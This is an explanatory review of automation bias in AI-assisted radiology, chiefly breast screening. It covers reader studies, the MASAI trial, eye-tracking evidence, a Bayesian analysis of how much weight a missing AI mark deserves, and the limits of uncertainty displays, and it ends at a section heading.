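# Reducing automation bias in AI-assisted radiology with uncertainty display, unaided reading and audits

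## How radiologists read with AI and how findings are missed

Radiologists are doctors who diagnose disease from medical images, such as X-rays, computed tomography (CT) scans, magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) and mammograms (breast X-rays). Many now read these images with the output of an artificial intelligence (AI) program displayed beside or on top of them. The program is usually a neural network trained on many past scans to detect one disease or a short list of diseases. It catches some findings that a tired or hurried doctor would miss. It also makes errors on some scans that the doctor would have read correctly alone, and a doctor who trusts its output too much (automation bias) can repeat those errors.

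Radiology has far more of this software than any other part of medicine. Of the 1,430 AI devices that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had authorised by the end of 2025, 1,094 were for radiology, according to *Clinical Specialty Expansion of AI-Enabled and Machine Learning–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee and Youn, 2026). *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices* (Mesko, 2026) reported that the total for all specialties had passed 1,600 by September 2026. Lee and Youn point out that authorised devices are not necessarily used, but use is now common too. In the United Kingdom, 75% of radiology departments use AI, up from 69% in 2024, and 58% use it to help find features on scans, according to the Royal College of Radiologists' *AI underused where it could deliver significant productivity gains, says RCR*, which draws on the college's 2025 workforce census,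 published in June 2026. In the United States, AuntMinnie's *AI tools may not meet breast radiologists' expectations in practice* reported in August 2026 that 47% of the 215 breast radiologists who answered a survey had brought in AI for cancer detection.

### What appears on the screen, and when

The simplest AI output is a label for the whole examination, such as "suspected pneumothorax" (a collapsed lung). A score rates the level of suspicion as a number or category. A box or other marker shows where the suspicious region lies, as does a heatmap, which colours the pixels that most influenced the result. Products often combine several of these. The readers in *Validation of a Deep Learning Model for Detecting Chest Pathologies* saw labels and boxes together on chest X-rays. Hall (2025), in *Mammography Study*, described an experiment by Jessie Gommers and colleagues in the Netherlands in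 which radiologists saw a category for the whole mammogram from the start and could click a button to show markers on individual lesions.

Some programs also write a draft report, which the radiologist edits and signs. This is still less common, with 11% of UK departments using AI for drafting, according to the Royal College of Radiologists. As of June 2026, the FDA did not appear to have authorised any device built on generative AI, the kind that composes text, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026). That month, Imaging Technology News' *FDA Grants Breakthrough Device Designation for AI That Drafts Radiology Reports* (2026) described a tool that drafts chest X-ray reports. The designation speeds up the FDA's review but does not allow the tool to be sold.

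On a scan where the program finds nothing, most of these outputs come down to an absence: no box, no alert, a low score. An AI miss, meaning a case with disease that the program does not flag, produces the same absence. Nothing on the screen separates it from a healthy scan. (A draft report is an exception of an awkward kind, since it may contain a sentence stating that the lungs are clear, which the radiologist then has to strike out.)

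The AI's output can arrive at three points. Before the read, a program can sort the worklist, the queue of scans waiting for a radiologist. *Enhancing Radiologist Efficiency with AI* compared a first-in, first-out queue with one where software moved suspected tears of the aorta to the top. This kind of sorting saves time. The review *Human–AI interaction and collaboration in radiology* (2026) cites a hospital where the average wait for a report on scans showing a blood clot in the lung fell from 59.9 to 47.6 minutes. It also cites a simulation in which the average wait for critical chest X-rays fell but the longest wait could grow, presumably because an emergency that the program misses moves down the queue. When a scan arrives at the top of the list with an alert, the radiologist also knows the program's finding before opening the image.

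During the read, the marks may appear on request or be visible from the start. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms* used the strongest version of the latter, instructing its readers to examine the AI's marks before the original images. After the read, the program checks an opinion that the radiologist has already formed. In one mammography programme that the 2026 review describes, AI checked examinations that two radiologists had both passed as normal, and any that it flagged went to an arbitrator. This found 0.7 to 1.6 extra cancers per 1,000 women. Output this late can add a finding, but it does not affect where the radiologists looked during their own read.

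### Counting right and wrong answers

A false negative is a diseased case that the reader passes as normal, and a false positive is a healthy case that the reader reports as abnormal. Sensitivity is the share of diseased cases that the reader catches, and specificity is the share of healthy cases that the reader correctly clears. Every reader has a threshold, the level of suspicion above which they report a finding. Lowering it catches more disease but also causes more false alarms, so sensitivity rises as specificity falls. Researchers therefore often also report the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a reader rates a randomly chosen diseased case as more suspicious than a randomly chosen healthy one. AUC measures how well the reader tells diseased cases from healthy ones, regardless of the threshold.

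Many of the experiments on AI are in breast screening, which has its own vocabulary. Radiologists record their verdict as a category on the American College of Radiology's BI-RADS scale: 0 means the reader needs more images, 1 and 2 mean normal or harmless, 3 means probably harmless, 4 and 5 mean suspicious enough for a biopsy, and 6 means a biopsy has already proved cancer. Recall means calling a woman back for further tests, although computer scientists use the word to mean sensitivity. In double reading, the standard in much of Europe, two radiologists read each mammogram, and discussion or a third reader settles disagreements. An interval cancer is one diagnosed after a negative screening examination and before the next one is due.

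The Swedish MASAI trial randomised about 106,000 women to AI-supported reading or ordinary double reading. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) summarises its results. With AI support, screening found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, and another 1.55 per 1,000 appeared as interval cancers. Screening therefore found 6.4 of every 7.95 cancers, which matches the trial's reported sensitivity of 80.5%. With double reading, the figures were 5.0 and 1.76, for a sensitivity of about 74%. Specificity was 98.5% in both groups, so about 15 of every 1,000 women without cancer were recalled unnecessarily.

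Most of that gain in sensitivity comes from the extra cancers found at screening. The fall in interval cancers was small, and chance could account for it (ratio 0.88, 95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The trial therefore shows that AI-supported reading did not clearly increase interval cancers, but it does not show that AI-supported reading reduced them. Interval cancers are also an imperfect count of misses, because some were not yet visible at screening, and a slow-growing cancer that everyone overlooked may not be found until the next screening round.

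### Search, recognition and decision

A reader can fail to report a visible abnormality for quite different reasons. Harold Kundel, Calvin Nodine and their colleagues separated them by tracking the eyes of clinicians who were looking for lung nodules, small round spots that may be cancer, on chest X-rays. Wu and Wolfe (2019), in *Eye Movements in Medical Image Perception*, set out the scheme:

- **Search error.** The eyes never land on the abnormality. A nodule lies behind the heart, for instance, and the reader checks only the open lung.
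- **Recognition error.** The eyes land on it briefly and move on. A faint nodule crosses a rib and never stands out from the bone.
- **Decision error.** The reader looks at it for a long time, or returns to it, and then dismisses it, perhaps as a blood vessel seen end-on.

Kundel and Nodine separated recognition errors from decision errors at 600 milliseconds of gaze within 2.8 degrees of the nodule, counting longer gazes as decision errors, according to *A review of eye tracking for understanding and improving diagnostic interpretation*. About 30% of the misses were search errors, 25% recognition errors and 45% decision errors. These boundaries are conventions, and a long gaze is only indirect evidence that the reader noticed something. The proportions are also specific to chest X-rays. *What do we know about volumetric medical image interpretation?* cites work in which decision errors made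 up a fairly small share of the misses on lung CT, and search errors almost disappeared in a virtual fly-through of the colon.

A box over a nodule should correct a search error, and probably a recognition error, because it draws the eyes to the spot and holds them there. It is only a second opinion in the case of a decision error, and the reader may reject it. Marks also draw the eyes away from other parts of the image. In the Gommers experiment, as Hall reported, radiologists reading with AI looked at the lesions for longer (5.4 seconds versus 4.4 without AI) but their gaze covered less of the breast (9.5% versus 11.1%). Sensitivity was 87.2% with AI and 81.7% without, a difference that could be due to chance. Experts generally look at less of an image than novices do because they know where disease tends to be, so narrower coverage is dangerous mainly when the cancer is somewhere the program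 has not marked.

Readers are also poor at noticing that they have looked at less. Wu and Wolfe describe an experiment in which people viewed photographs of everyday scenes and then clicked on the spots where they had just looked. The participants did no better than when they guessed where someone else might have looked.

### Why rare disease is easier to miss

People miss more targets when targets are rare. *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* describes a laboratory search task by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues in which volunteers missed 7% of targets when half the displays contained one, 16% when a tenth did and 30% when one in a hundred did. Breast cancer is even rarer among women screened in North America, at three or four in every 1,000, according to *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception*.

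Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, tested the effect on radiologists at work. Over nine months, they added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to the daily workload of a hospital's 14 breast radiologists, keeping cancer at about 1% of cases. Later, six of these radiologists read all 100 mammograms in one laboratory session, where half the cases had cancer. The 14 radiologists missed 30% of the cancers in the clinic, while the six missed 12% of them in the laboratory. Seven of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic were found by all six laboratory readers.

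Besides prevalence, the two settings differed in that the laboratory readers knew they were in a study and that no patient depended on them. Evans and colleagues argue that this should, if anything, have made them less careful. The pattern matches controlled experiments, where rarity mainly shifts people's thresholds, so they call fewer ambiguous shapes targets and stop searching sooner. The false alarm rate was also lower in the clinic, at 20% against 27% in the laboratory, though that difference could be due to chance.

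AI does not solve this problem. Wolfe, commenting on the Gommers experiment, pointed out that if software removed half of all screening mammograms as normal, cancer prevalence among the rest would rise only from about 0.4% to 0.8%. Cancers that the program misses and the radiologist must catch are rarer still. If four women in 1,000 have cancer and the program flags nine cancers in ten, it misses one cancer in every 2,500 examinations.

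### How a reader study works

Much of the evidence on AI and missed findings comes from reader studies. Researchers collect past cases whose answers they know, and radiologists read each one twice, once with the AI output (aided reading) and once without (unaided reading). Because the cases and readers are the same, any difference in results should come from the AI. In *Assistive AI in Lung Cancer Screening*, a typical example, each reader read half the cases aided and half unaided, waited a month, and then read them all again with the conditions swapped.

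The wait between readings, or washout, lets readers' memory of the cases fade. *Systematic review of the performance evaluation of clinicians* found gaps as short as two to six hours and as long as two months, and cites a recommendation of at least two weeks. Readers remember difficult cases longest, which is a problem because AI is most likely to change the answer in those cases. If the gap is very long, however, a reader's standards can drift.

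Reading half the cases with AI first and the other half unaided first spreads any leftover memory evenly between the two conditions. Otherwise, memory favours whichever reading comes last. In *Comparative analysis of diagnostic performance in mammography*, the four readers worked unaided first and with AI six weeks later, so anything they remembered favoured the AI. *AI-Assisted Brain Tumor MRI Reporting and Treatment-Planning Segmentation* put the AI session first to avoid overstating the benefit. In a study of harm, that order would exaggerate the harm because memory would favour the unaided readings.

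Nearly every reader study uses a set of cases with a higher share of cancers than ordinary screening, because at four cancers per 1,000 women, a researcher who wanted 100 cancers would otherwise need 25,000 mammograms. The prevalence effect implies that readers will catch a larger share of cancers in such a study than in the clinic, with or without AI. The study's sensitivities are therefore best used to compare its own arms.

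Researchers who want to study the AI's mistakes have to enrich for those too, and this affects the result even more. Let *a* be the share of diseased cases that the program flags, *h* the readers' sensitivity on those cases, and *m* their sensitivity on the AI misses. Then:

aided sensitivity = *a* × *h* + (1 − *a*) × *m*

In an invented example, readers catch 80% of disease unaided, 95% when the program flags it and 50% when it does not. If the program flags 90% of diseased cases, aided sensitivity is 90.5%, so the AI helps. If the test set is changed so that the program misses half of the diseased cases, aided sensitivity falls to 72.5% and the AI seems to do harm, although the readers behave the same way. An overall average from a test set with many AI errors is therefore a poor guide to performance in the clinic. The figure to look for is *m*, compared with the same readers' unaided sensitivity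 on the same cases.

Readers' knowledge of the study design also matters. In the lung study, readers knew that the set contained extra cancers, but not how many. In the aneurysm study, readers were unaware of the design and were first shown five cases that the AI had got right, to build trust. This probably makes readers rely on the AI more than a warning about planted errors would.

These percentages all depend on the reference standard, which is how the researchers determined which cases have disease. Evans and colleagues counted a case as cancer if a biopsy confirmed it and as healthy if no cancer appeared for at least two years. A shorter follow-up would count some missed cancers as healthy cases and inflate everyone's sensitivity, while a much longer one would count tumours that had not yet formed at the time of the scan as misses. When there is no biopsy or follow-up, researchers often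 use the consensus of an expert panel, as the brain tumour study did with three physicians. If the panel overlooks a lesion that the AI and the radiologist also missed, this joint miss is recorded as two correct answers.

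## Automation bias and how much it adds to missed findings

Automation bias means giving an automated suggestion more weight than its reliability warrants, so that the reader repeats its errors. The phrase comes from aviation. According to *Computer Aided Detection*, a handbook chapter by Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues on software for reading mammograms, Mosier and colleagues used it in 1998 for pilots in a flight simulator. Skitka and colleagues then ran a similar experiment on students watching simulated instruments. They told the students that the automated aid sometimes failed and that the other instruments never did, but many students still followed the aid when the instruments contradicted it. Those students clearly trusted the aid too much, since the other instruments showed the right answer. Radiologists have no infallible instrument to check against, so it is much harder to tell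 when they trust an aid too much.

The pilots made two kinds of error, and radiologists can make both. In an omission error, the program fails to flag a scan that shows disease, and the reader passes it as normal but would have reported it without the program. In a commission error, the program flags something harmless and the reader reports it as disease. Missed findings come mostly from omission errors, but a commission error can also contribute when the program marks a harmless spot and overlooks a cancer elsewhere. If a radiologist recalls a woman because of the harmless spot, the recall counts as correct, but the follow-up tests may examine the wrong place. Alberdi and colleagues reviewed 5,839 reading forms from a British trial and found that about 13.5% of the recalls of women with cancer were based on a harmless feature, whether or not the readers had used the software.

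Complacency is narrower than automation bias. It is a lapse of attention in which the reader searches less carefully because the program is there. This can cause an omission error, but a reader can also search the whole image, find the cancer and then dismiss it because the program did not mark it. Some researchers dislike the word "complacency" because it implies the reader is at fault for a problem that often lies in the tool.

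Anchoring means staying too close to the first opinion, whether it came from the AI or the reader, and it can hide the influence of AI. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, Cîrlig, Olaru and colleagues (2026) asked ten trainee radiologists to rate 223 breasts, then four weeks later showed them the AI output together with their own earlier ratings. The trainees changed only 9.7% of the ratings. Perhaps the AI had little influence on them, or perhaps they were reluctant to contradict themselves. The study's design makes it impossible to tell which.

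Loss of skill develops over months or years, as readers get less practice at finding disease alone, and would be present even with the software switched off. Automation bias affects the case at hand and stops when the output is removed. Readers can also give the output too little weight, which is called automation neglect. Agarwal and colleagues found it in an experiment with radiologists, so readers do not always err by trusting the software too much.

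Automation bias is hardest to distinguish from justified reliance. A reader who follows a very accurate program will sometimes make an error they would have avoided alone. Some researchers count any such error as automation bias, but here it counts only if the reader gave the program more weight than its track record justified. Most experiments measure the extra errors without establishing whether readers gave the program too much weight.

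### Cancers that the program does not flag

Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026), in *Automation bias in action*, compared how the same readers did with and without AI on cancers that the AI missed, which is the comparison most relevant to missed findings. Ten readers from the NHS Breast Screening Programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 mammograms unaided while a camera tracked their eyes. Six weeks later they read the same cases with Lunit, a commercial program that outlined every region it scored at 10 or more out of 100 for suspicion. The researchers had picked cases on which the program did badly. It missed 14 of the 40 cancers and flagged 14 of the 20 healthy women.

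On the 14 cancers that the AI missed, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% (ten cancers) unaided to 39% (five or six) aided. The drop is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.002, according to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*) or to memory of the cases, which would have favoured the aided session because it came second. But every reader did the sessions in that order, so if they had become more reluctant to recall women by the second session, the resulting drop in sensitivity would have looked like an effect of the AI.

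With the AI, readers did become more reluctant to call things suspicious, at least on some cases. On the 14 healthy women whom the program flagged, specificity rose from 21% to 39%, whereas commission errors would have lowered it. According to Hall (2026), in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias*, the researchers' explanation is that readers gave the false prompts a quick and superficial look. Alternatively, the scores may have reassured them. AuntMinnie reproduced one healthy mammogram on which the program had drawn three outlines, with scores of 35, 35 and 10. Six of the ten readers marked something suspicious on it when they worked alone, but only two did with the AI. Researchers count an outline with a score of 10 out of 100 as a false alarm, but a radiologist may well read it as "probably nothing". If the scores also reassured readers about the cancers, that would explain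 both the higher specificity and the cancers they missed with the AI.

The experiment was a small pilot. It tested one vendor's product, included only six healthy women whom the AI correctly cleared, and used readers who had little experience with AI. However, software that predates today's neural networks had an effect in the same direction.

Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2004), in *Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography*, studied R2 ImageChecker, a program that earlier evaluations had found marked about 90% of cancers and placed about two marks on the average case. Twenty British film readers used it on 60 cases, half of them cancers. The program had left nine of the cancers unmarked and had marked another 11 only in the wrong place. The readers recalled so few of these women that the researchers suspected the films were too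 hard, so they asked 19 other readers to try the same films without the program. These readers recalled 46% of the unmarked cancers, compared with 21% for those who had used the program. Six of the 30 cancers were probably invisible on the films, and excluding them raised the figures to 54% without the program and 33% with it.

The two groups consisted of different readers, who were not randomly assigned. The group without the program also did better on the cancers that the program had marked correctly (90% against 81%), though that gap could be due to chance. If the gap instead reflects weaker readers in the aided group, it accounts for about nine of the 25 percentage points lost on unmarked cancers, leaving 16 that the missing marks could explain.

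All the aided readers had also learned from using the program in an earlier trial, where each set of 60 cases had only one or two unmarked cancers alongside six to 11 unmarked healthy cases. The new set had nine unmarked cancers and 18 unmarked healthy cases, and the researchers did not warn anyone about the change. Of the ten readers who filled in a questionnaire afterwards, five thought the marks had been more useful than before because fewer were distracting.

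### Searching less, or dismissing more

In their handbook chapter, Alberdi and colleagues describe three ways in which a missing mark could lead to a missed cancer. The reader may stop searching early. Or the reader may notice something doubtful, see that the program has not marked it, and let it go. The third way is subtler: a reader who knows that the marks are coming may be laxer in the preliminary read, leaving borderline findings for the program to settle. Such a reader never changes "recall" to "do not recall" because of a missing mark, and so follows the manufacturer's instructions to the letter. (The label on the R2 program warned users not to drop a finding because the device had failed to mark it.)

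Eye tracking can partly separate these. When the AI missed a cancer, the readers in the Taib experiment made 0.44 fixations per second with the AI and 0.47 without it. The researchers took this as a sign of reduced search, but the drop was only about 6%, while the readers using the AI missed nearly half of the cancers they had found alone. A fixation rate for the whole image also cannot show whether readers looked at the cancer. Reduced search may be part of the explanation, but it is unlikely to be most of it.

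The Dutch eye-tracking experiment supports the same conclusion, though it measured a benefit of AI. In *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search*, Gommers, Verboom and colleagues had 12 breast radiologists read 150 mammograms, half of them with cancer. AI support raised the AUC from 0.93 to 0.97, and the radiologists looked at the lesions for longer. They did not look at them any sooner, with the first fixation coming after 3.8 seconds with AI and 3.4 without, a difference that could be due to chance. Reading time hardly changed. The AI therefore seems to have helped more by changing how the radiologists judged areas they would have looked at anyway than by directing their eyes to cancers. If AI can change radiologists' judgment in this way, it can presumably also lead them to dismiss a cancer they would otherwise have reported.

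The reading forms from the British trial support this. Readers were more likely to consider a lesion malignant when the program had marked it, even if they had also noticed it without the program. When the program had not marked a cancer, they were less likely to detect it or to call it malignant. The manufacturer had designed the marks only to draw attention, but readers treated them as a diagnosis. The benefit for marked cancers and the harm for unmarked ones cancelled out, so the trial as a whole found that the software made no difference to sensitivity.

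### Wrong alerts and the protection of experience

The best-known experiment in this field, *Automation Bias in Mammography* by Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, mixes omission and commission errors. In it, 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms, each with a BI-RADS category that supposedly came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. The table shows how often the radiologists chose the correct category.

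| Radiologists' experience | Suggestion correct | Suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

These numbers measure how often radiologists chose the wrong category, not how often they missed cancer. Choosing category 4 when the correct category was 5 counted as an error, although both lead to a biopsy. The radiologists saw a suggestion with every mammogram, so the experiment compares some mammograms with others and cannot show how many of the errors they would have made anyway. The most experienced radiologists were better at resisting wrong suggestions. When the suggested category was too high, the least experienced group leaned towards it more than three times as strongly as the most experienced group.

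*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms* includes the missing comparison with unaided reading, but only for commission errors, in which readers accept a false alarm. Nine radiologists looked for aneurysms, bulges in the arteries of the brain, on 20 scans, half of which had at least one false alarm from the AI. The three least experienced readers rated 19 of 30 falsely flagged spots as certainly clear without the AI but only seven with it, and their recommendations for a follow-up MRI rose from nine to 21. The three most experienced readers rated 19 of 30 as certainly clear both times. In real practice, fear of being sued may account for some of the extra follow-up. Two radiologists said it would make them feel compelled to follow up an AI alert that they personally doubted.

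Overall, the AI helped these readers find aneurysms, raising sensitivity from 0.88 to 0.97 and leaving specificity at 0.79. Many readers said they trusted the manufacturer to have tuned the software for high sensitivity, and they showed little concern about what it might overlook. This attitude is the most likely to cause omission errors, but the experiment could not detect them because it included no aneurysms that the AI had missed.

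Experience may protect less well against a missing mark than against a false alarm, but the evidence is mixed. Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues (2026), in *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, gave 20 trainees written descriptions of invented breast cases, each with an AI estimate of the risk of cancer. When the estimate for a malignant case was wrong, junior trainees chose the right management in 48% of cases, compared with 92% when it was correct. Senior trainees did no worse with a wrong estimate (96%) than with a correct one (88%). But in these descriptions, someone else had already found the abnormality. Readers in the Taib experiment had to find it themselves, and they lost 32 points despite a median of 14 years' experience.

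Good readers might be more vulnerable when the program misses a cancer, because weaker readers are more likely to have missed it anyway. In the British trial data, the older software helped the less sensitive readers detect easy cancers but made the most sensitive readers worse at detecting difficult ones. The handbook chapter cites a similar finding about spelling and grammar checkers, where errors that the software failed to flag did more damage to the work of skilled writers than to that of unskilled ones.

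Similar experiments have repeatedly found that wrong advice affects readers, including one by Bernstein and colleagues on chest X-rays. In another, by Pesapane and colleagues in Milan, readers followed deliberately wrong advice in about a third of cases, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *Women's Imaging Insider*. It is less clear that people defer to machines more than to each other. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, a second reader saw a first opinion from either an AI or a human colleague. When the first opinion was wrong, the odds that the second reader reached the right answer were about twice as high if it had come from the AI. Final accuracy was still lower with the AI as first reader (80.8% against 85.0%), because it raised more false alarms at the chosen threshold. Part of what these experiments call automation bias may be the ordinary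 influence of seeing any other reader's opinion.

### How much should a missing mark count?

Suppose that a radiologist is 80% sure that a mass is cancer and then sees that the program has not flagged it. A perfectly rational reader would not ignore this, and Bayes' rule gives the size of the correction. The quantity needed is the negative likelihood ratio, which is the share of cancers that the program leaves unflagged divided by the share of healthy cases that it leaves unflagged. If it leaves 9% of cancers and 90% of healthy cases unflagged, the ratio is 0.1. The calculation then runs as follows:

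1. A probability of 80% is the same as odds of 4 to 1.
2. Multiplying the odds by 0.1 gives 0.4 to 1.
3. Odds of 0.4 to 1 are a probability of 0.4 / 1.4, or about 29%.

A negative likelihood ratio of 0.1 is realistic but generous to the AI. Imaging Technology News (2025) reported that one program caught 74.4% of cancers with a specificity of 86.3%, which gives a ratio of about 0.3. Counting its intermediate scores as positive lowered the ratio to about 0.1 but would have meant recalling 41.8% of all women. With a ratio of 0.3, a negative AI result should lower the radiologist's estimated probability of cancer from 80% to only about 54%.

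Even a 29% probability of cancer is more than enough to recall someone. Healio's *Q&amp;A* (2025) reported that the MASAI trial found 262 cancers among 1,027 recalls with ordinary double reading and 338 among 1,110 with AI support, so between 26% and 30% of the recalled women had cancer. That average includes women with obvious cancers, so the least suspicious finding that still led to a recall must have had a much lower probability. A reader who initially puts the probability at 80% and drops the case because the AI didn't mark it has therefore given the AI too much weight.

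The answer changes when the reader is less certain. Suppose the recall threshold is 5%, an invented figure. With a ratio of 0.1, any unflagged finding that the reader had put below about 34% should fall under the threshold, so the rational decision is not to recall. Some of those findings will be cancers that the reader would have recalled without the program. An ideal reader therefore makes omission errors too, and accepts them because following the program also spares many healthy women a recall. Many of the findings the AI missed in the Taib experiment were probably ambiguous, since the readers missed 29% of them even without the AI. Some of the 32-point loss could therefore be justified in the same way.

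There are two reasons to think that not all of this shift was justified, or at least that real readers should move less than the formula suggests. The first is that the formula treats the program's error as independent of how hard the case is, but cancers that are hard for people tend to be hard for software too. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model*, which used Norwegian screening data, found that two versions of a program gave their highest score to 87.1% and 93.5% of the cancers that radiologists had detected at screening, but to only about 45% of interval cancers. When a finding is subtle, a missing mark is therefore much weaker evidence that the patient is healthy than the program's overall record implies. Readers should trust a missing mark least in borderline cases, where they are most tempted to rely on it.

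The other reason concerns the test sets. In the Taib experiment, the program missed 35% of the cancers and correctly cleared 30% of the healthy women. If the screen was blank when the program missed a cancer, blank screens were slightly more common among women with cancer than among healthy women, and a reader who knew this would have ignored them. A reader who knew only how such products perform in ordinary screening would have found a blank screen reassuring, and would have missed cancers despite reasoning correctly. The experiment cannot distinguish these readers from ones who trust AI too much in general. To do that, researchers would have to ask readers for the probability of cancer before and after the output appears, and compare the change with Bayes' rule.

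Alberdi and colleagues point out that telling readers to disregard missing marks would be "normatively incorrect", because the absence of a mark carries information. A remedy that brings readers to the right level of trust will therefore still leave the justified omission errors. Removing those errors too would mean recalling more healthy women.

### From the laboratory to a screening programme

Whether AI causes more missed cancers overall depends on how often it is right. Let *s* be the share of cancers that the program flags, *g* the gain in the readers' sensitivity on those cancers, and *l* the loss on the rest. Then:

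net change in sensitivity = *s* × *g* − (1 − *s*) × *l*

If the program flags 90% of cancers and readers lose 32 points on the other 10%, the loss costs 3.2 points overall. To break even, the gain on the flagged cancers must exceed 3.2 / 0.9, or about 3.6 points. The required gain rises steeply as the program gets worse:

| Share of cancers flagged (*s*) | Gain needed to offset a 32-point loss |
|---|---|
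| 95% | 1.7 points |
| 90% | 3.6 points |
| 80% | 8.0 points |
| 65% | 17.2 points |

The last row matches the Taib test set, where the program flagged 26 of 40 cancers. In the Dutch eye-tracking experiment, sensitivity rose by 5.5 percentage points across all cancers, including those the AI missed. That rise would exceed the threshold at 90%, although it could be due to chance.

As a rough estimate, automation bias would cause 0.15 to 0.29 extra missed cancers per 1,000 women screened, or one for every 3,400 to 6,800 women. Ordinary double reading in MASAI found 5.0 cancers per 1,000 women. Judging by the Norwegian figures, an AI program would fail to give its top score to between 6.5% and 12.9% of such cancers, or 0.3 to 0.6 per 1,000 women. The estimate assumes that automation bias would make readers miss 45% of those, the same proportion as in the Taib experiment (32 of 71 points). This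 is an illustration built from three countries' data, and it is probably too high because it treats every cancer below the top score as unflagged. It still indicates that automation bias adds few missed cancers across a screening programme, despite its very large effect on each AI miss, because AI misses are rare.

Laboratory conditions could also lead researchers to overstate or understate the loss per AI miss. Researchers often build up trust before showing wrong suggestions, as Dratsch and colleagues did with ten correct ones, and this probably exaggerates the loss. But half or more of the cases in these experiments have cancer, and people miss more targets when targets are rare, so the loss in practice could be larger. Patterson and Kunar (2024), in *The message matters*, describe over-reliance on computer aids in searches for rare cancers too, with more misses when the aid fails. Long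 use of a good program may increase the loss further. Alberdi and colleagues doubt the common assumption that readers grow out of automation bias as they learn a tool's weaknesses, because readers mostly learn that the tool is reliable. A radiologist who meets one AI miss in 2,500 examinations, and may hear about it two years later or never, has little chance to learn those weaknesses.

MASAI is the best available check on this because it counted cancers among women in routine screening. The AI program scored each examination from 1 to 10. Two radiologists read those that scored 10, and one radiologist read the rest. Readers could always see the score, and they could also see marks on examinations that scored 8 or more. Most women in the AI group therefore had one radiologist read their mammogram, while women in the control group had two. If automation bias outweighed the benefits of AI,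 the AI group should have had more interval cancers than the control group.

In *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI support raised interval cancers by more than 20%, a limit they had set in advance. They found no such rise, and the upper end of the confidence interval was an increase of 18%. The AI group had fewer interval cancers that had already reached stage T2 or above, meaning larger or more advanced tumours (38 against 48), though the researchers offer this only as a description.

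This is good evidence against a large net harm, but much weaker evidence about automation bias itself. An 18% rise would have been about 0.3 extra interval cancers per 1,000 women, slightly more than the entire harm estimated above, so the trial could not have ruled out that harm even if nothing had offset it. Any such harm was also offset by better detection, as screening in the AI group found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women. Radiologists in the trial may well have missed cancers that they would have caught without the program, while the program more than made up for those misses elsewhere. Preventing any such misses while keeping the gain in detection would improve screening further.

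Kristina Lång, who leads the MASAI trial, told AuntMinnie in *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, reduces workload* that the researchers are now running the same program on the control group's mammograms. This will identify the examinations that the program would have scored as low risk but that radiologists read without a score. Comparing these with the low-risk examinations in the AI group should show how much a reassuring score changes what radiologists find in practice.

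## Model uncertainty and whether it flags the model's own misses

When an AI program marks nothing on a scan, the reader can't tell whether it has correctly cleared the scan or missed a cancer. An uncertainty display is meant to help by showing how likely the program's output is to be wrong. *Can an Emerging AI Framework Reduce Potential Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026) describes one that sorts AI results on mammograms into reliable positives, reliable negatives and an uncertain zone, where radiologists should rely on their own assessment.

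The argument that such a display will reduce missed findings has four premises:

1. The model is unsure where it is wrong, so its uncertainty is high on the scans where it misses disease.
2. The display conveys this to the reader.
3. The reader then searches harder.
4. The search finds the lesion.

All four premises have to hold for the same scan. If each held 80% of the time, given that the earlier ones held, the display would stop the reader from repeating about 41% (0.8⁴) of the AI misses they would otherwise have repeated. Premises 2 to 4 depend on how radiologists respond, which only experiments with readers can settle. Premise 1 depends only on the software, and the display can't prevent more of these repeated misses than the share for which premise 1 holds. On a confident miss, where the model misses disease and assigns low uncertainty to the result, the display gives no warning. The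 three-zone design would place that scan among the reliable negatives, which could reassure the reader more than a blank screen would.

*Just how sure are you?* (2026), a study of models that answer questions about medical images, plots the share of a model's errors that fall below each level of confidence. This measure is useful for testing premise 1 if the errors counted are the AI's missed findings. The share of misses that get a warning should then be compared with the share of all scans that get one, because a display that marks 60% of scans as uncertain will catch about 60% of the misses by chance.

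### Scores, probabilities and uncertainty

A suspicion score only ranks scans. In the MASAI trial, a score of 10 did not mean that cancer was certain, and a score of 5 did not mean a 50% chance.

If a program's probabilities are calibrated, one in five of the cases it gives a 20% probability has the disease. Calibration is a property of groups of cases, and a useless program can be calibrated. If four women in 1,000 have cancer, a program that gives every woman a probability of 0.4% is perfectly calibrated but cannot distinguish the women who have cancer from those who do not.

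Researchers often calibrate a trained model with Platt scaling, which fits a rising curve that converts the model's scores into observed frequencies. *Overconfidence and Calibration in Medical VQA* (2026) tried this on general-purpose models answering radiology questions. For one of them, Qwen3-VL-8B, the calibration error of its stated confidence fell only from 0.25 to 0.21. Even a perfect fit would leave the cases in the same order, so a cancer ranked near the bottom would stay there.

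An uncertainty estimate describes how far to trust the output. A calibrated probability already provides one, since a program that clears a scan at 2% will be wrong on one such scan in 50. It does not reveal where the doubt comes from, however. Ghesu, Georgescu and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying and Leveraging Predictive Uncertainty for Medical Image Assessment*, separate three sources:

- **Data uncertainty** lies in the image, such as a faint shadow that experts would argue about. More training does not remove it.
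- **Model uncertainty** comes from having too few training examples of a certain kind, and more data reduces it.
- **Distributional uncertainty** arises when the new scans differ systematically from the training scans, for instance because a hospital has bought a different scanner.

### Entropy and the lesion that does not register

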